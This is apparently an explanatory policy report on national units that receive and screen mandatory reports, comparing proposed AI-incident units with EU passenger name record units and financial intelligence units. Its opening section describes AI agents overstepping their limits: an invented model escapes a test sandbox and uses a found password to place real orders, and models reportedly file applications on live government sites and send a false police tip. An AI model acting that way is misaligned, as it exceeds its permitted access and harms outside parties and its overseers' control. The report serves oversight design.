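# National Units That Receive and Screen Mandatory Reports from AI Developers

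## What a national screening unit does

A national screening unit is an office that a state designates to receive legally required reports from companies, check them against preset criteria, and pass the results to whoever should act on them, including other governments. States already run such offices for airline passenger data and banks' reports of suspicious transactions. The idea is newer for artificial intelligence and has mostly not been put into practice. The reports would come from frontier developers, the few firms that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, and would cover what those models can do and what has gone wrong with them.

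An invented case shows the work involved. Company A is testing an unreleased model as an agent, meaning that the model uses software tools to carry out a long task by itself. Its instructions confine it to a practice copy of a supplier's ordering system. An engineer reading the logs finds that, after the practice copy crashed the previous week, the model looked for the real system, got in with a password it found in a settings file, and placed four orders. The supplier's staff assumed the orders were mistakes and cancelled them, and nobody lost money. Company A writes a report.

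*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a similar case, which Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, disclosed in October 2026. A model was working on a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the live form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications there.

### The four steps: receipt, screening, decision, sharing

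Before the unit can receive anything, somebody has to decide what the company must send. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) lists four things that a reporting system has to specify: which events count, what information a report contains, who must or may file one, and who gets the information afterwards. Setting a deadline is tricky because a company may not notice an incident on the day it happens, as with Company A. In a second Anthropic episode that Hoefer describes, a model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July, Anthropic detected it in late September, and the police heard in early October. Anthropic told the police fairly quickly after discovering the tip, but they complained of a delay of roughly two months. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) suggests a phased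 duty for severe incidents, in which the company sends a short notice soon after discovery and can amend it as it investigates.

The unit screens the report by comparing it with fixed criteria, so the outcome depends heavily on which criteria the state has chosen. Under the EU AI Act, a "serious incident" requires actual harm. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists the harms that qualify: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Four cancelled orders fall far short of this definition. But in October 2026 three US agencies (the standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA) published voluntary guidance that uses a different concept, the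 control incident. Hoefer explains this as an agent taking significant uninstructed actions that compromise the controls its operator put in place, whether or not anyone outside the company is affected. Company A's report probably meets this second definition, though an official would still have to judge whether cancelling four orders is "significant".

Which of the two results is wrong depends on what the state is looking for. If it wants to find models that escape their controls, the European criterion yields a false negative because it misses a real risk. If it only wants to find injuries and damage, the American criterion yields a false positive.

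The official in charge then decides whether to do nothing, ask Company A for the complete logs, send auditors, or escalate the case to a minister. Some rules leave this decision open. Others contain a trigger, which is a criterion that obliges someone to act once it is met, for instance by notifying a neighbouring state within a day. A trigger avoids arguments at a bad moment, but the unit will lose credibility if cancelled orders keep setting it off.

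The unit's last step is to share reports, because Company A's supplier may be in another country and rival developers may be running the same kind of test with the same flaw. Not every report is worth sharing, though. In the industries that Wei and Heim studied, national and international systems concentrate on incidents that are severe, that point to greater risks ahead, or that a whole industry can learn from. Wei and Heim also cite US cybersecurity as a warning. There, 22 federal agencies run at least 45 reporting requirements, some of them duplicates, and the results are hard to combine, which is a fair argument for having one office.

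*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) divides incident reporting into three similar steps: collecting and filing reports, filtering out spurious ones, and analysing and responding to the rest. A national screening unit also passes results to other governments.

### Who reports, who is screened, who has the records

A reporting duty involves three roles. The reporting party must send the report, the screened party is the one whose conduct or product is judged against the criteria, and the data holder has the underlying records. An airline that sends in booking data is both reporting party and data holder, while the passenger is the screened party. Pesticide reporting divides these roles among many more parties. Wei and Heim describe an American system in which farm workers, poison control centres, doctors, laboratories and hospitals all supply information about harm from products that somebody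 else made.

Company A's model broke out of the test, its servers hold the logs, and its staff wrote the report. AI developers are usually in this position, which gives them both the means and a motive to withhold information.

The developer's records are indispensable but incomplete, and outsiders sometimes hold part of the evidence. The Philadelphia police had the false tip from July but learned where it came from only when Anthropic notified them in October. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* also points out that the companies that run and monitor agents may not see their downstream effects. Automated monitoring misses a lot even inside a company's own service. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

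### Three kinds of mandatory disclosure

Company A's report is an incident report, which a company files because something happened. There are two other kinds of disclosure, and a unit would struggle to interpret incident reports without them.

One kind of report is a notice that a model exists or that its training has crossed a size threshold. The developer can file it before anything has gone wrong, even before training has finished. These notices give the unit a list of developers that should be reporting, which helps it notice when one unexpectedly stops. The other kind is a periodic risk assessment, in which the developer describes the dangers it sees in its models, how it tested for them and what safeguards it uses. If Company A's last assessment put the chance of a model leaving its test environment at almost zero, four stray orders look much more serious, because they cast doubt on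 everything else in that assessment.

### Training compute, and why laws use it

Somebody must also decide which companies owe these disclosures. The main approach so far relies on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that a computer performs to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers with decimals. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, separate this total from a chip's speed, which engineers measure in FLOP per second. Their example is the Nvidia A100, a chip that can perform 312 trillion operations per second. Over a week, which has 604,800 seconds, that comes to

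312 × 10¹² FLOP/s × 604,800 s ≈ 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP) poses "systemic risk" and requires its developer to notify the European Commission. Performing that many operations in a week would take about 53,000 chips running at a full speed of 312 trillion operations per second each. A 2023 US executive order, since rescinded, set its notification threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP, which would take about 530,000 of the same chips a week.

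Counting the operations used in training is an indirect way to identify dangerous models. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) concedes that regulating by capability would be more direct, but developers often learn what a model can do only after they have trained or even released it. They can easily estimate compute before training. Compute also tracks cost, so the reporting duty falls on firms that can afford it. Heim and Koessler add that a cloud provider can verify the figure without disclosing trade secrets, so compute is one of the few facts about a model that someone other than the developer may have data on. Compute is linked to capability by the scaling laws, an empirical pattern in which models trained with more compute make smaller prediction errors, and smaller errors tend to go with greater capability.

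Compute is only loosely linked to risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes capability as an imperfect proxy for risk and compute as a more indirect one. Heim and Koessler report that changes made after the main training run can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in compute would. Training methods also grow more efficient, so models below the threshold gradually become able to do what once required a model above it. Developers had also been using about four times as much compute each year, and at that rate compute grows from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ in about twenty months.

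Sources also disagree about which operations to count. The recitals of the EU Act include those used for fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model. Heim and Koessler would leave them out because fine-tuning usually took around 1% as much compute as the main training run. That figure dates from 2024, and the argument is weaker if developers now use a larger share of their compute after the main run.

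They conclude that compute should serve as an initial filter and should not by itself determine what safeguards a model needs. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) likewise treats it as a way to pre-select models for closer attention. In the invented case, the threshold can establish that Company A must report, but it does not indicate whether four unauthorised orders are dangerous.

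### Licensing, testing and public databases

A screening unit, unlike a licensing authority, does not decide beforehand whether a company may train or release a model. Company A can go on testing unless an official has a separate power to stop it. A bill that two members of the US House introduced in November 2026 comes close to licensing. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the National Security Agency would review models before release, and that deployment would generally depend on whether the developer carried out the agency's recommendations.

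A screening unit works from what others send in, whereas a testing institute, such as the one the British government set up in 2023, examines models directly and produces its own evidence. One office could do both jobs, and its experience testing models would probably make it better at screening.

Public incident databases are the easiest to confuse with a screening unit, since they also collect reports and apply entry criteria. The best known, the AI Incident Database, opened in November 2020 and relies on voluntary filing. Wei and Heim note that most of its top contributors come from civil society and that such databases often lack the details needed to learn from a failure. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (2022) describes a problem that any screening unit will face. After two years, the database had a backlog of reports that did not meet the criteria for an incident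 but seemed too important to discard, so it added a second category for them, called "issues". Company A's four orders, placed by an unreleased model in an internal test, would reach such a database only if the company or the supplier disclosed them publicly.

### Where the idea came from

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) is the fullest early proposal for AI reporting. The team came from universities, policy institutes and Google DeepMind, itself a frontier developer. The paper sorts the information into three groups. Details of development and deployment, such as upcoming training runs, would go only to government. The other two groups, risks and harms (including near misses) and descriptions of safeguards, would also go to other developers and independent experts. A developer would receive other companies' information only if it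 contributed its own.

Kolt and colleagues say that governments receiving reports need the security to protect the information, the technical competence to understand it, the resources and legal authority to respond, and enough independence to respond impartially. They describe the next steps more loosely and give officials no fixed criteria to apply. If a report concerned a new biological capability, for example, national security experts could propose further tests of the model or new governance measures. They doubt that one body should receive every report, since a biosecurity agency may be better able to assess a biological one. They expect companies to worry about trade secrets, reputation and legal liability. If reporting becomes law, they suggest protecting those who take part from liability and penalizing negligent or deliberate misreporting.

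Wei and Heim reviewed incident reporting in nine American industries, including aviation, nuclear power, rail and healthcare, and identified seven choices that anyone designing an incident reporting system has to make. The right-hand column below applies their scheme to a national screening unit.

| Dimension | Options in Wei and Heim | For a screening unit |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning about safety, or accountability for harm | Undecided, and the choice affects most of the others |
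| Actors | Users, victims, third parties, companies, employees, governments | Developers send, one national office receives |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights, security | Company A's case is a safety incident with a security side |
| Level of risk | Hazard, situation, near miss, harm event | Company A's report counts only if near misses do |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Mandatory |
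| Anonymity | Open, confidential, anonymous | Open or confidential, since the unit must know who filed |
| Action afterwards | Information sharing, public disclosure, audit, regulatory action | Sharing at least |

The first level of risk, a hazard, is a flaw in the system, such as a password left where a model can read it. A hazard becomes a situation once the system meets an outside environment in which the flaw matters. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, and a harm event is one that caused harm. Most of the information comes from near misses. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm.

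The hardest choice is the policy goal. Few systems pursue both learning and accountability, because people who fear a fine do not volunteer their mistakes. American aviation avoided this problem by having NASA, which does not regulate airlines, run the voluntary reporting system. It has received more than two million reports since 1975. When the railways copied the system, only 23 of some 800 companies joined. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers, who compete fiercely and share little, would behave more like the airlines than the railways.

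A legal mandate deals with the reluctance to join, but much then depends on how the criteria are worded. Some US states exempted encrypted data from their breach-reporting rules, so companies did not report thefts in which the thief had also taken the encryption key.

### What exists so far

No national unit yet performs all four steps for AI. As of November 2025, Wei and Heim counted four jurisdictions with incident reporting mandates specific to general-purpose AI: China, the European Union, California and South Korea. (*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) recognises only the European mandate as of May 2026, but this overlooks at least California, where state law has required reports since January.) China's rule requires companies to report illegal content, not models that exceed their instructions. In the EU, reports on high-risk systems go to national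 authorities, and reports on the largest general-purpose models go to the EU's AI Office. California's reporting portal belongs to a state government.

In October 2026, a White House task force called incident disclosure an obligation, but its statement named no penalties (Aydogan, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*, 2026). A week later, the head of the task force still described the reporting process as something to develop, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). Bills that would make reporting compulsory had not become law by late November, according to Tam's briefing on frontier AI rules, *United States*. Fischer and Presta wrote that same month in *AI Goes Off Script* (2026) that companies decide how, when and what to report after such incidents. That description fits the US federal level better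 than the EU or California, where the law already sets deadlines.

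## Passenger information units: airline data checked against set criteria

Every EU country except Denmark has a screening unit for air passengers, and these units carry out all four steps: receipt, screening, decision and sharing. Their legal basis is *Directive (EU) 2016/681 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), usually known as the PNR Directive. A passenger name record, or PNR, is the file that an airline keeps on a booking. Airlines must send these files to a national office, the passenger information unit, which searches them for people who may have a part in terrorism or serious crime. (An EU directive sets a result and leaves each government to write the national law. The deadline for this one was 25 May 2018.)

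### What the airlines send

A government designates an authority that fights terrorism and serious crime, or a branch of one, as its passenger information unit. Several countries may share a unit. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2020), a review of the system's first two years, found units in interior ministries, border guards and state security agencies.

Airlines must send passenger data for every flight between the EU and a country outside it, and governments may extend the duty to flights inside the EU. The file's contents, which the European Parliament and Council listed in an annex, include names, contact details, travel dates, the full itinerary, payment details and the travel agent. Airlines send the file 24 to 48 hours before departure, which gives the unit a day or two to work before the passenger lands, and send it again once boarding has closed. The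 unit must immediately delete any data that is not on the list.

Airlines have to send only the data they already hold for their own business. They use the "push" method, in which the airline transmits a copy and officials have no access to its reservation system. The European Parliament and Council made push compulsory because it protects passengers' data better. It also lets the airline control what it hands over, which is harmless as long as the airline has no reason to withhold anything.

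### Watch lists and criteria

The unit can compare a file with police databases to see whether the passenger is on a wanted list or the passport is stolen. It can also check the file against "pre-determined criteria". The European Commission gives the example of a passenger who pays cash for a last-minute ticket on a route that drug traffickers often use. Some units look for luggage that does not suit the length of the stay, or for a route that is both longer and more expensive than a tourist or business traveller would choose.

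The criteria are meant to find people a watch list misses, since a watch list mainly catches people the police already know. In one of the Commission's cases, a unit had written criteria after several drug smugglers were arrested. A passenger with no police record matched those criteria and was arrested on landing with 4 kg of heroin. An office that receives AI reports would have to rely almost entirely on criteria, because there is no watch list of dangerous models to compare a report with.

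Under the Directive, the unit writes the criteria and reviews them "regularly", with no fixed interval, in cooperation with the police and other authorities that will receive the results. The criteria must be "targeted, proportionate and specific", and they should keep the number of innocent people flagged to a minimum. They may never be based on a passenger's race, ethnicity, politics, religion, philosophy, health, union membership, sex life or sexual orientation.

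Governments were slow to put all this into effect. In 2020 the Commission found that four countries had not correctly written the ban on discriminatory criteria into national law. Some had only just started to use criteria, which take more skill and analysis than a database search.

### After a match

An official must review each match individually and decide whether to pass it to the police or another authority. That authority may not make a decision that seriously affects the passenger based only on the automated result. Some false positives are easy to clear up, such as when a passenger merely shares a name with someone on a watch list.

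The unit must also send "all relevant and necessary" data on the people it identifies to the units of other member states. It answers reasoned requests from those units and from Europol, the EU's police agency. The European Commission says requests between units work well, with refusals rare and answers taking between a few hours and a few days. But many countries had never sent data to another country without a request. Officials blamed the vague wording. Some units took "relevant and necessary" to include any watch-list match, while others judged each case separately, and some said they had no staff to work out what other countries might need. A duty that depends on the sender's judgement seems to produce little sharing. A fixed rule for when to send data would probably produce more, though much of the data might be useless to the receiving country.

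In some countries the police also told the unit very little about what happened to the people it had referred to them. They cited confidentiality and data protection, and many investigations were still open. Without this feedback, a unit cannot tell which of its criteria work, so it has little evidence to use when it reviews them.

The Directive lets units keep the files for five years. After six months the unit masks names, contact details and anything else that identifies the passenger, and officials then need approval from a court or another competent authority to see them. The Commission defended the long period partly by arguing that units need old bookings to test new criteria and to learn what ordinary travel looks like.

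### The Court of Justice ruling of 2022

A Belgian human rights group, the Ligue des droits humains, challenged Belgium's version of the law, which applied the system to trains, road transport and ships as well as aircraft. Belgium's Constitutional Court referred the case (C-817/19) to the Court of Justice of the EU. The *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2022) described the system as a surveillance regime that is "continuous, untargeted and systematic", but upheld the Directive because the judges thought its provisions could be read narrowly enough to respect the rights to privacy and data protection. Their reading changed the Directive so much that one commentary is titled *A Directive altered beyond recognition*.

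| Subject | Text of the Directive | The Court's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Databases | Any "relevant" police database | Only databases of people and objects that authorities are looking for |
| Crimes | Terrorism, and listed crimes with a maximum sentence of at least three years | The same crimes, but only with some objective link to air travel |
| Flights inside the EU | Governments may include all or some | All flights only during a real terrorist threat, for a limited time; otherwise selected routes or airports |
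| Storage | Five years for everybody | Six months for everybody, and up to five years only with objective evidence of a risk |
| Police requests for stored data | Outside approval only after six months | Prior approval by a court or independent body from the start, except in urgent cases |

Belgium had let its unit approve the release of masked data. The Court of Justice of the EU ruled against this because the unit is a crime-fighting authority, and some of its staff may be on loan from the police requesting the data.

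The judges accepted that units may screen everyone who flies into or out of the EU. They reasoned that if the law exempted certain groups or regions, offenders could use the exemption to avoid the check. Compute thresholds for AI developers create this kind of exemption.

The Court also tightened the conditions on criteria. Even neutrally worded criteria must not put people of one religion or ethnic origin, for instance, at a particular disadvantage in practice. Criteria must target people whom officials could reasonably suspect, and can do so based on how passengers prepare and make their journeys. They must also take account of circumstances in the passenger's favour. A hypothetical rule that flags last-minute cash tickets might have to exempt somebody who rebooked because the airline had cancelled the original flight. When the unit reviews its criteria, it must use its experience to reduce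 false positives.

In the best-known part of the ruling, the Court interpreted the word "pre-determined" as excluding machine-learning systems that can change the criteria, or the weight of each one, without human intervention or review. Its main reason was that such systems are opaque. If nobody can find out why a program flagged a passenger, the official who reviews the match has nothing to check, and the passenger cannot effectively contest the result in court, for example by showing that it was discriminatory.

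The scope of the exclusion is unclear. Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, called the passage ambiguous and read it as allowing machine learning to help set criteria only under very strict conditions. If software found a pattern in old bookings and proposed a rule, and an official then read and adopted it, this would seem to satisfy the Court's wording because a person had reviewed the change. But the objection about opacity would still apply if the rule were too complicated for the official to explain.

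The authorities need not reveal the units' criteria during the administrative procedure, but the passenger must be able to understand how the criteria work well enough to decide whether to sue. If the passenger sues, the judges must be able to examine the criteria, and the passenger must too unless state security is at stake.

### How many matches are real

Most matches turn out to be wrong. The Court of Justice of the EU, citing a European Commission review, noted that human reviewers rejected at least five out of six of the people flagged by the automated step in 2018 and 2019. According to the review, the automated step flagged 0.25% of all passengers in 2018 and officials passed on 0.04%, which means that they rejected 84% of those flagged. In 2019 the figures were 0.59% and 0.11%, so officials rejected 81%. The Court's "at least five out of six", or 83%, is therefore slightly too high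 for 2019.

The judges did not think this error rate made the system unsuitable, since it had also found people who did present a risk. But they said its suitability essentially depends on the human check, and they required each unit to give its reviewers their own clear and objective criteria.

A high error rate is hard to avoid when a test looks for something rare. The share of flagged cases that are real depends on three quantities:

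- the base rate *b*, the share of all passengers who really are offenders
- the sensitivity *s*, the share of offenders whom the criteria flag
- the specificity *c*, the share of innocent passengers whom the criteria leave alone

share of flagged cases that are real = (*s* × *b*) / (*s* × *b* + (1 − *c*) × (1 − *b*))

The top of the fraction is the offenders whom the criteria catch. The bottom is everybody they flag, guilty or innocent.

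In an invented example, 100 out of a million passengers are smugglers, a base rate of 0.0001. The criteria flag 80% of the smugglers, so they catch 80 and miss 20. They also flag 0.5% of the 999,900 innocent passengers, which is about 5,000 people.

80 / (80 + 5,000) ≈ 1.6%

More than 98% of the matches are false positives, even though the criteria correctly clear 99.5% of innocent passengers. They flag about 0.5% of all passengers, which is close to the real rate for 2019.

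Making the criteria more sensitive hardly helps. If they caught all 100 smugglers, the share of real cases among the people flagged would rise only to about 2%. If they instead flagged a tenth as many innocent people, it would rise to about 14%. It would also reach about 14% if smugglers were ten times as common, which is a good reason to aim criteria at routes where smuggling is frequent.

The human check works as a second test. Suppose officials pass on 90% of the smugglers and 15% of the innocent people among the matches. The police then receive 72 smugglers and 750 innocent passengers. The officials have rejected 84% of the matches, as the real units did in 2018, yet only about 9% of the people they pass on are smugglers. The Court's figure therefore gives no reason to think that the one person in six whom officials pass on is guilty.

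The Commission's percentages also combine watch-list matches with criteria matches, so they cannot be used to judge how well the criteria work alone. False negatives are even harder to count, because nobody knows how many offenders flew without triggering a match. An AI unit would probably start from a higher base rate, since developers would send it incidents rather than records of every model use. That higher rate would not establish how well fixed criteria sort those incidents.

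### Changes since the ruling

Some governments appear to have resisted the ruling. In November 2022, members of the European Parliament told the Commission they were worried about attempts to get around it, particularly for flights inside the EU, as Agence Europe reported in *Commission assures MEPs that Member States want to comply*. Two years later the Commission was preparing a public consultation on the Directive's efficiency and effectiveness, according to *EC consults on Passenger Name Records Directive* (2024), a notice from ERA, an association of regional airlines.

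Booking data also have a basic weakness because passengers supply the details themselves and the airline does not verify them. Units can compare them with advance passenger information, the identity details that airlines usually take from travel documents at check-in. The Council of the EU's *Passenger name record* explains that separate regulations cover the collection and transfer of advance passenger information.

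The system has spread beyond the EU. By 1 December 2026, agreements that let Iceland and Switzerland receive booking data from airlines flying between them and the EU had come into force, according to The Brussels Times' *EU expands Passenger Name Record data-sharing to Iceland and Switzerland*. The EU already had agreements with the United States, Australia, Norway, the United Kingdom and Canada, and expected one with South Korea. Under the two new agreements, airlines send the booking data directly, so Iceland and Switzerland do not have to wait for an EU unit to decide that something is worth sharing.

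### Why the airlines cooperate

The airline holds the data, but a match does not imply that the airline did anything wrong. The airline also needs the booking file to sell the ticket and fly the passenger. It sends every booking, so it does not have to decide which customers look suspicious, as a bank does before reporting them.

Connecting the airlines still took a lot of work. One country may deal with as many as 180 of them, and the small ones took especially long. Every government has penalties for airlines that fail to send their data, but the European Commission found in 2020 that governments had imposed them only in exceptional cases. It described relations with the industry as generally collaborative.

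Passengers may have something to hide, but the airline that reports their bookings has little to gain by leaving one out. A smuggler can give a false telephone number, or pay by card to avoid a rule about cash, but cannot travel without a booking in the airline's system. The airline sends that booking to the unit along with all the others.

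## Financial intelligence units: banks that must report suspicion

A bank, unlike an airline, must pick out the transactions that look criminal and report only those to a financial intelligence unit, the national office that receives such reports. Most countries have one. The Egmont Group, an international network of these units, has 186 members, according to Money Laundering Bulletin's *Egmont Group looks ahead to more systematic information exchange*. The units look mainly for the funding of terrorism and for money laundering, which is moving criminal money so that it appears legitimate.

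### From the bank to the police

*Connecting the Dots* (Freigang, Marinoni and Subramaniam, 2026), written for the anti-corruption group Transparency International, compares the financial intelligence units of 20 countries. Banks in all 20 must file suspicious transaction reports. Many countries extend the duty to estate agents, accountants and lawyers, though coverage has large gaps. A good report explains what the customer did and why it looked wrong.

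Most units get far more reports than their staff can read, so they sort them first. Some search for keywords or links to earlier reports. One unit in the Americas scores each report as low, medium or high risk, and its analysts read the high-risk ones while software processes the rest. In Brazil, only about 5% of reports reach a human analyst.

The analyst compares the report with other records. Of the 20 units, 14 can directly search a register of who really owns companies, 11 can search police data and eight can search tax records. In one French case, a mayor's bribes were disguised as funding for local sports organisations. Each payment looked legitimate by itself, and the unit found the scheme only by connecting several bank accounts.

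The unit then sends its findings to the police, prosecutors, tax authorities or bank supervisors. The American unit, the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), instead lets law enforcement search its database directly. Thirteen of the 20 units can also suspend a suspicious payment. The French unit can do so for up to ten working days, which gives a prosecutor time to get a seizure order.

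Investigators use much more of the intelligence they request than of what the unit sends unprompted. Freigang and colleagues found that investigators in some countries used up to 97% of the intelligence they had requested and as little as 3% of the unprompted intelligence, although both came from the same data. Investigators who request intelligence already have a case, but someone has to find the time to open a case from an unprompted tip.

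### Suspicion and the cash threshold

American banks file two main kinds of report. One is the currency transaction report, which a bank must file for any cash transaction above $10,000. Because the threshold is fixed, a clerk can apply it without judging whether a crime is involved, and an inspector can check afterwards whether the bank complied. But criminals can read the rule too, so someone with $27,000 in cash may make three deposits of $9,000 to avoid a report.

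In 1996 the United States added the suspicious activity report, which a bank files when it considers something suspicious, such as three deposits of $9,000. *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2006) describes the definition as deliberately vague, so that criminals cannot plan around it and banks have to keep learning how laundering works. EU law likewise sets no minimum sum for reporting a suspicion (Transparency International EU, *European Union legislative framework on Financial Intelligence Units (FIUs)*, 2026).

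The drawback of requiring banks to report suspicion is that people disagree about what counts as suspicious. China has "ordinary" reports and "key" reports, and key reports are for cases where a bank "evidently" suspects laundering. Some Chinese institutions told international evaluators that they would not file even an ordinary report without signs of a specific underlying crime. That standard is hard to meet in corruption cases, because a bank can rarely tell that a payment was a bribe.

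American figures allow a rough comparison of the two triggers. FinCEN (2025) counted 4.7 million suspicion reports and 20.5 million cash reports in the 2024 fiscal year. Based on figures from the IRS (2026), the US tax agency, about 89% of its criminal investigations that began with a report of this kind began with a suspicion report, and 9% with a cash report. A suspicion report is therefore roughly 40 times as likely as a cash report to start an IRS investigation. Cash reports are more useful in cases that are already open than in starting new ones. Accounting Today's *IRS-CI uses bank filings in nearly all investigations* reports that the main subjects of 66.8% of IRS investigations were linked to cash reports, compared with nearly 80% for suspicion reports.

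### The crying-wolf model

A bank that fails to report a money launderer may be fined, but a bank that reports an honest customer pays no penalty. (One false report concerned Bob Dole, the former presidential candidate.) Takáts built a mathematical model of where this imbalance leads. It has one bank, one government and one transfer, which may or may not be laundering:

1. The bank decides whether to examine the transfer, which costs money. If it does, it gets a high or low signal of laundering, which is usually right.
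2. The bank decides whether to file a report, which costs a little more. The government learns only that the bank has reported, not how strong its suspicion was.
3. The government investigates, with more effort where laundering is more likely.
4. If the government proves laundering and the bank had not reported it, the bank pays a fine.

For example, suppose that 100 of 1,000 transfers are laundering and the bank's signal is right 80% of the time. The signal is high for 80 laundering transfers and 180 honest ones, and low for 20 laundering transfers and 720 honest ones. If the bank reports only the transfers with high signals, it files 260 reports, 31% of which involve laundering. Of the 740 transfers it does not report, 2.7% are laundering.

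The bank will start reporting low-signal transfers as well once a report costs less than the fine it can expect for staying silent:

*c* < *q* × *I* × *F*

Here *c* is the cost of a report, *q* is the chance that a low-signal transfer is laundering, *I* is the chance that the government uncovers laundering the bank did not report, and *F* is the fine. If a report costs $50 and the government uncovers 5% of unreported laundering, the tipping point is

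$50 / (0.027 × 0.05) ≈ $37,000.

With a fine above $37,000, the bank reports all 1,000 transfers. Only 10% of the reported transfers involve laundering, the same share the government would find by picking transfers at random. In the model, the government puts effort into each transfer in proportion to the chance that it involves laundering. The government catches about 47 of the 100 launderers when the bank reports selectively, but when the bank reports everything, it has to spread its effort evenly and catches 18 or 19, no more than if the bank had reported nothing.

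A very low fine fails too. If examining a transfer costs the bank $10, the bank will not do it unless the fine is at least $5,750. As the fine increases, prosecutions therefore rise at first and later fall.

Takáts mainly recommends lowering fines that have become excessive. He argues that heavy penalties make sense for deterring criminals, but that banks are "honest informants" and too much pressure distorts what they report. He also suggests charging banks a fee for each report. Every extra report makes the others a little less useful, and a fee would give the bank a reason to take that into account. The government could return the money to the industry as a whole. His third proposal is a safe harbour, a period in which a bank with a good reporting record cannot be fined.

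Two other results are less intuitive. The first is that fines should go down when laundering becomes more harmful, because the government will then investigate harder, which itself puts more pressure on banks. If the government in the example uncovered 10% of unreported laundering instead of 5%, the tipping point would drop to $18,500. After the attacks of September 2001, the United States investigated more but raised fines instead of lowering them. The second result is that cheaper reporting makes over-reporting worse. If a report in the example cost less than about $3.70, no fine would work, since any fine high enough to make the bank examine transfers would also make it report all of them. Software that drafts reports could lower the cost of reporting.

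The assumption most open to challenge is that a unit learns nothing from a report except that the bank filed it. Real reports contain names, amounts and an explanation, so a capable unit can recover some of the information that over-reporting obscures. Brazil and the Netherlands both receive many reports for the size of their economies. Evaluators doubted the quality of Brazil's reports, but they praised the Dutch unit's ability to process large numbers of reports and rated the Netherlands' use of financial intelligence highly.

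### What the figures show

Takáts tested the model on American data up to 2004. FinCEN's fines for failing to file rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. Reports from banks and similar institutions grew by about 20,000 a year in the late 1990s and by about 45,000 a year from 2001. Money-laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. In 2005 FinCEN warned that institutions seemed to think they could avoid trouble by filing more reports, whether or not the conduct was suspicious.

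This evidence fits the model but does not prove it, because prosecutors may have had other priorities after 2001 and nobody can measure how much laundering took place. Evidence from Italy is more encouraging. Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting*, compared banks before and after inspections and found that inspected banks filed more reports, and that the increase was not confined to low-quality ones. The two findings are compatible if Italian banks had been under too little pressure, since the model also predicts that strengthening a weak incentive improves results.

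The number of suspicion reports in the United States has risen slowly, from 4.3 million in the 2022 fiscal year to 4.7 million in 2024. OlarteMoure's *Where Dirty Money Stops* (2026) gives FinCEN's figure for 2025 as 4.8 million. Many countries have trouble with the quality of reports. Freigang and colleagues found signs of this problem in at least 14 of the 20 countries they studied, and France's unit received 15% more reports in 2023 while the information in them got worse.

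The share of reports that leads to an investigation is much harder to find. American agencies mostly publish the share of investigations that used reports instead. The IRS checked 94% of its criminal cases against bank filings in the 2025 fiscal year. About 15.4% of active FBI investigations were directly linked to suspicion or cash reports in 2023, according to RegReport's *In 23 annual review FinCEN shows how money laundering reports linked to 15% of crime investigations* (2024). These figures show that the database is useful, but they would be much the same even if most reports in it were worthless.

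RegReport also gives FinCEN's count of 21,927 suspicion reports that were used in work on terrorism, organised crime, corruption and similar offences. That is about 0.5% of the 4.6 million filed in the same year. The count may include older reports and leave out other uses, so the true share of reports used could be quite different.

### The bank's own failings

A suspicion report is about a customer, but it also records what the bank knew and when. If a bank reports in June that a client has been moving suspicious sums since January, its supervisor may ask what the bank did in the meantime. Late reports are common. In Italy, 31.9% of those filed in 2024 arrived more than two months after the transaction. The FinCEN Files, an investigation by the journalists' network ICIJ and BuzzFeed News, found that banks had often kept processing high-risk payments and filed reports only after the press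 had exposed the scheme.

EU law protects a bank from liability for a report made in good faith. It also requires the financial intelligence unit to tell supervisors about the quality and quantity of each bank's reports, and how promptly the bank answers questions. The protection seems to cover reporting a customer, but not any poor checks by the bank that the report may reveal.

AmSouth Bank in the United States paid $50 million for failing to file suspicious activity reports, about twice as much as Riggs Bank or Arab Bank paid for similar failures. Regulators formally punish a bank for lacking proper procedures to detect and report suspicious activity, but Takáts argues that in practice they judge those procedures by whether the bank caught the transactions that look suspicious in hindsight. Since a bank cannot know in advance which transactions those will be, it has good reason to report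 anything doubtful.

A prosecutor in Mississippi also brought a criminal case against AmSouth, which alarmed other banks because several authorities could now punish them for the same lapse. In 2005 the federal government centralised such prosecutions. Takáts adds that the regulator of national banks deliberately leaked a memo saying it had no zero-tolerance policy. Officials seem to have concluded that banks had become too frightened.

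### Sharing reports through the Egmont Group

Laundered money often crosses borders, so a unit may need records that only a foreign unit can get. Members of the Egmont Group exchange requests and replies through an encrypted network, the Egmont Secure Web, and many can do so without a treaty or bilateral agreement. According to the Egmont Group's *Operational Guidance for FIU Activities and the Exchange of Information* (2024), the group's charter and its principles for exchanging information are binding on members, but its more detailed advice is not. A member can be suspended from the network, which severely disrupts its work with other units.

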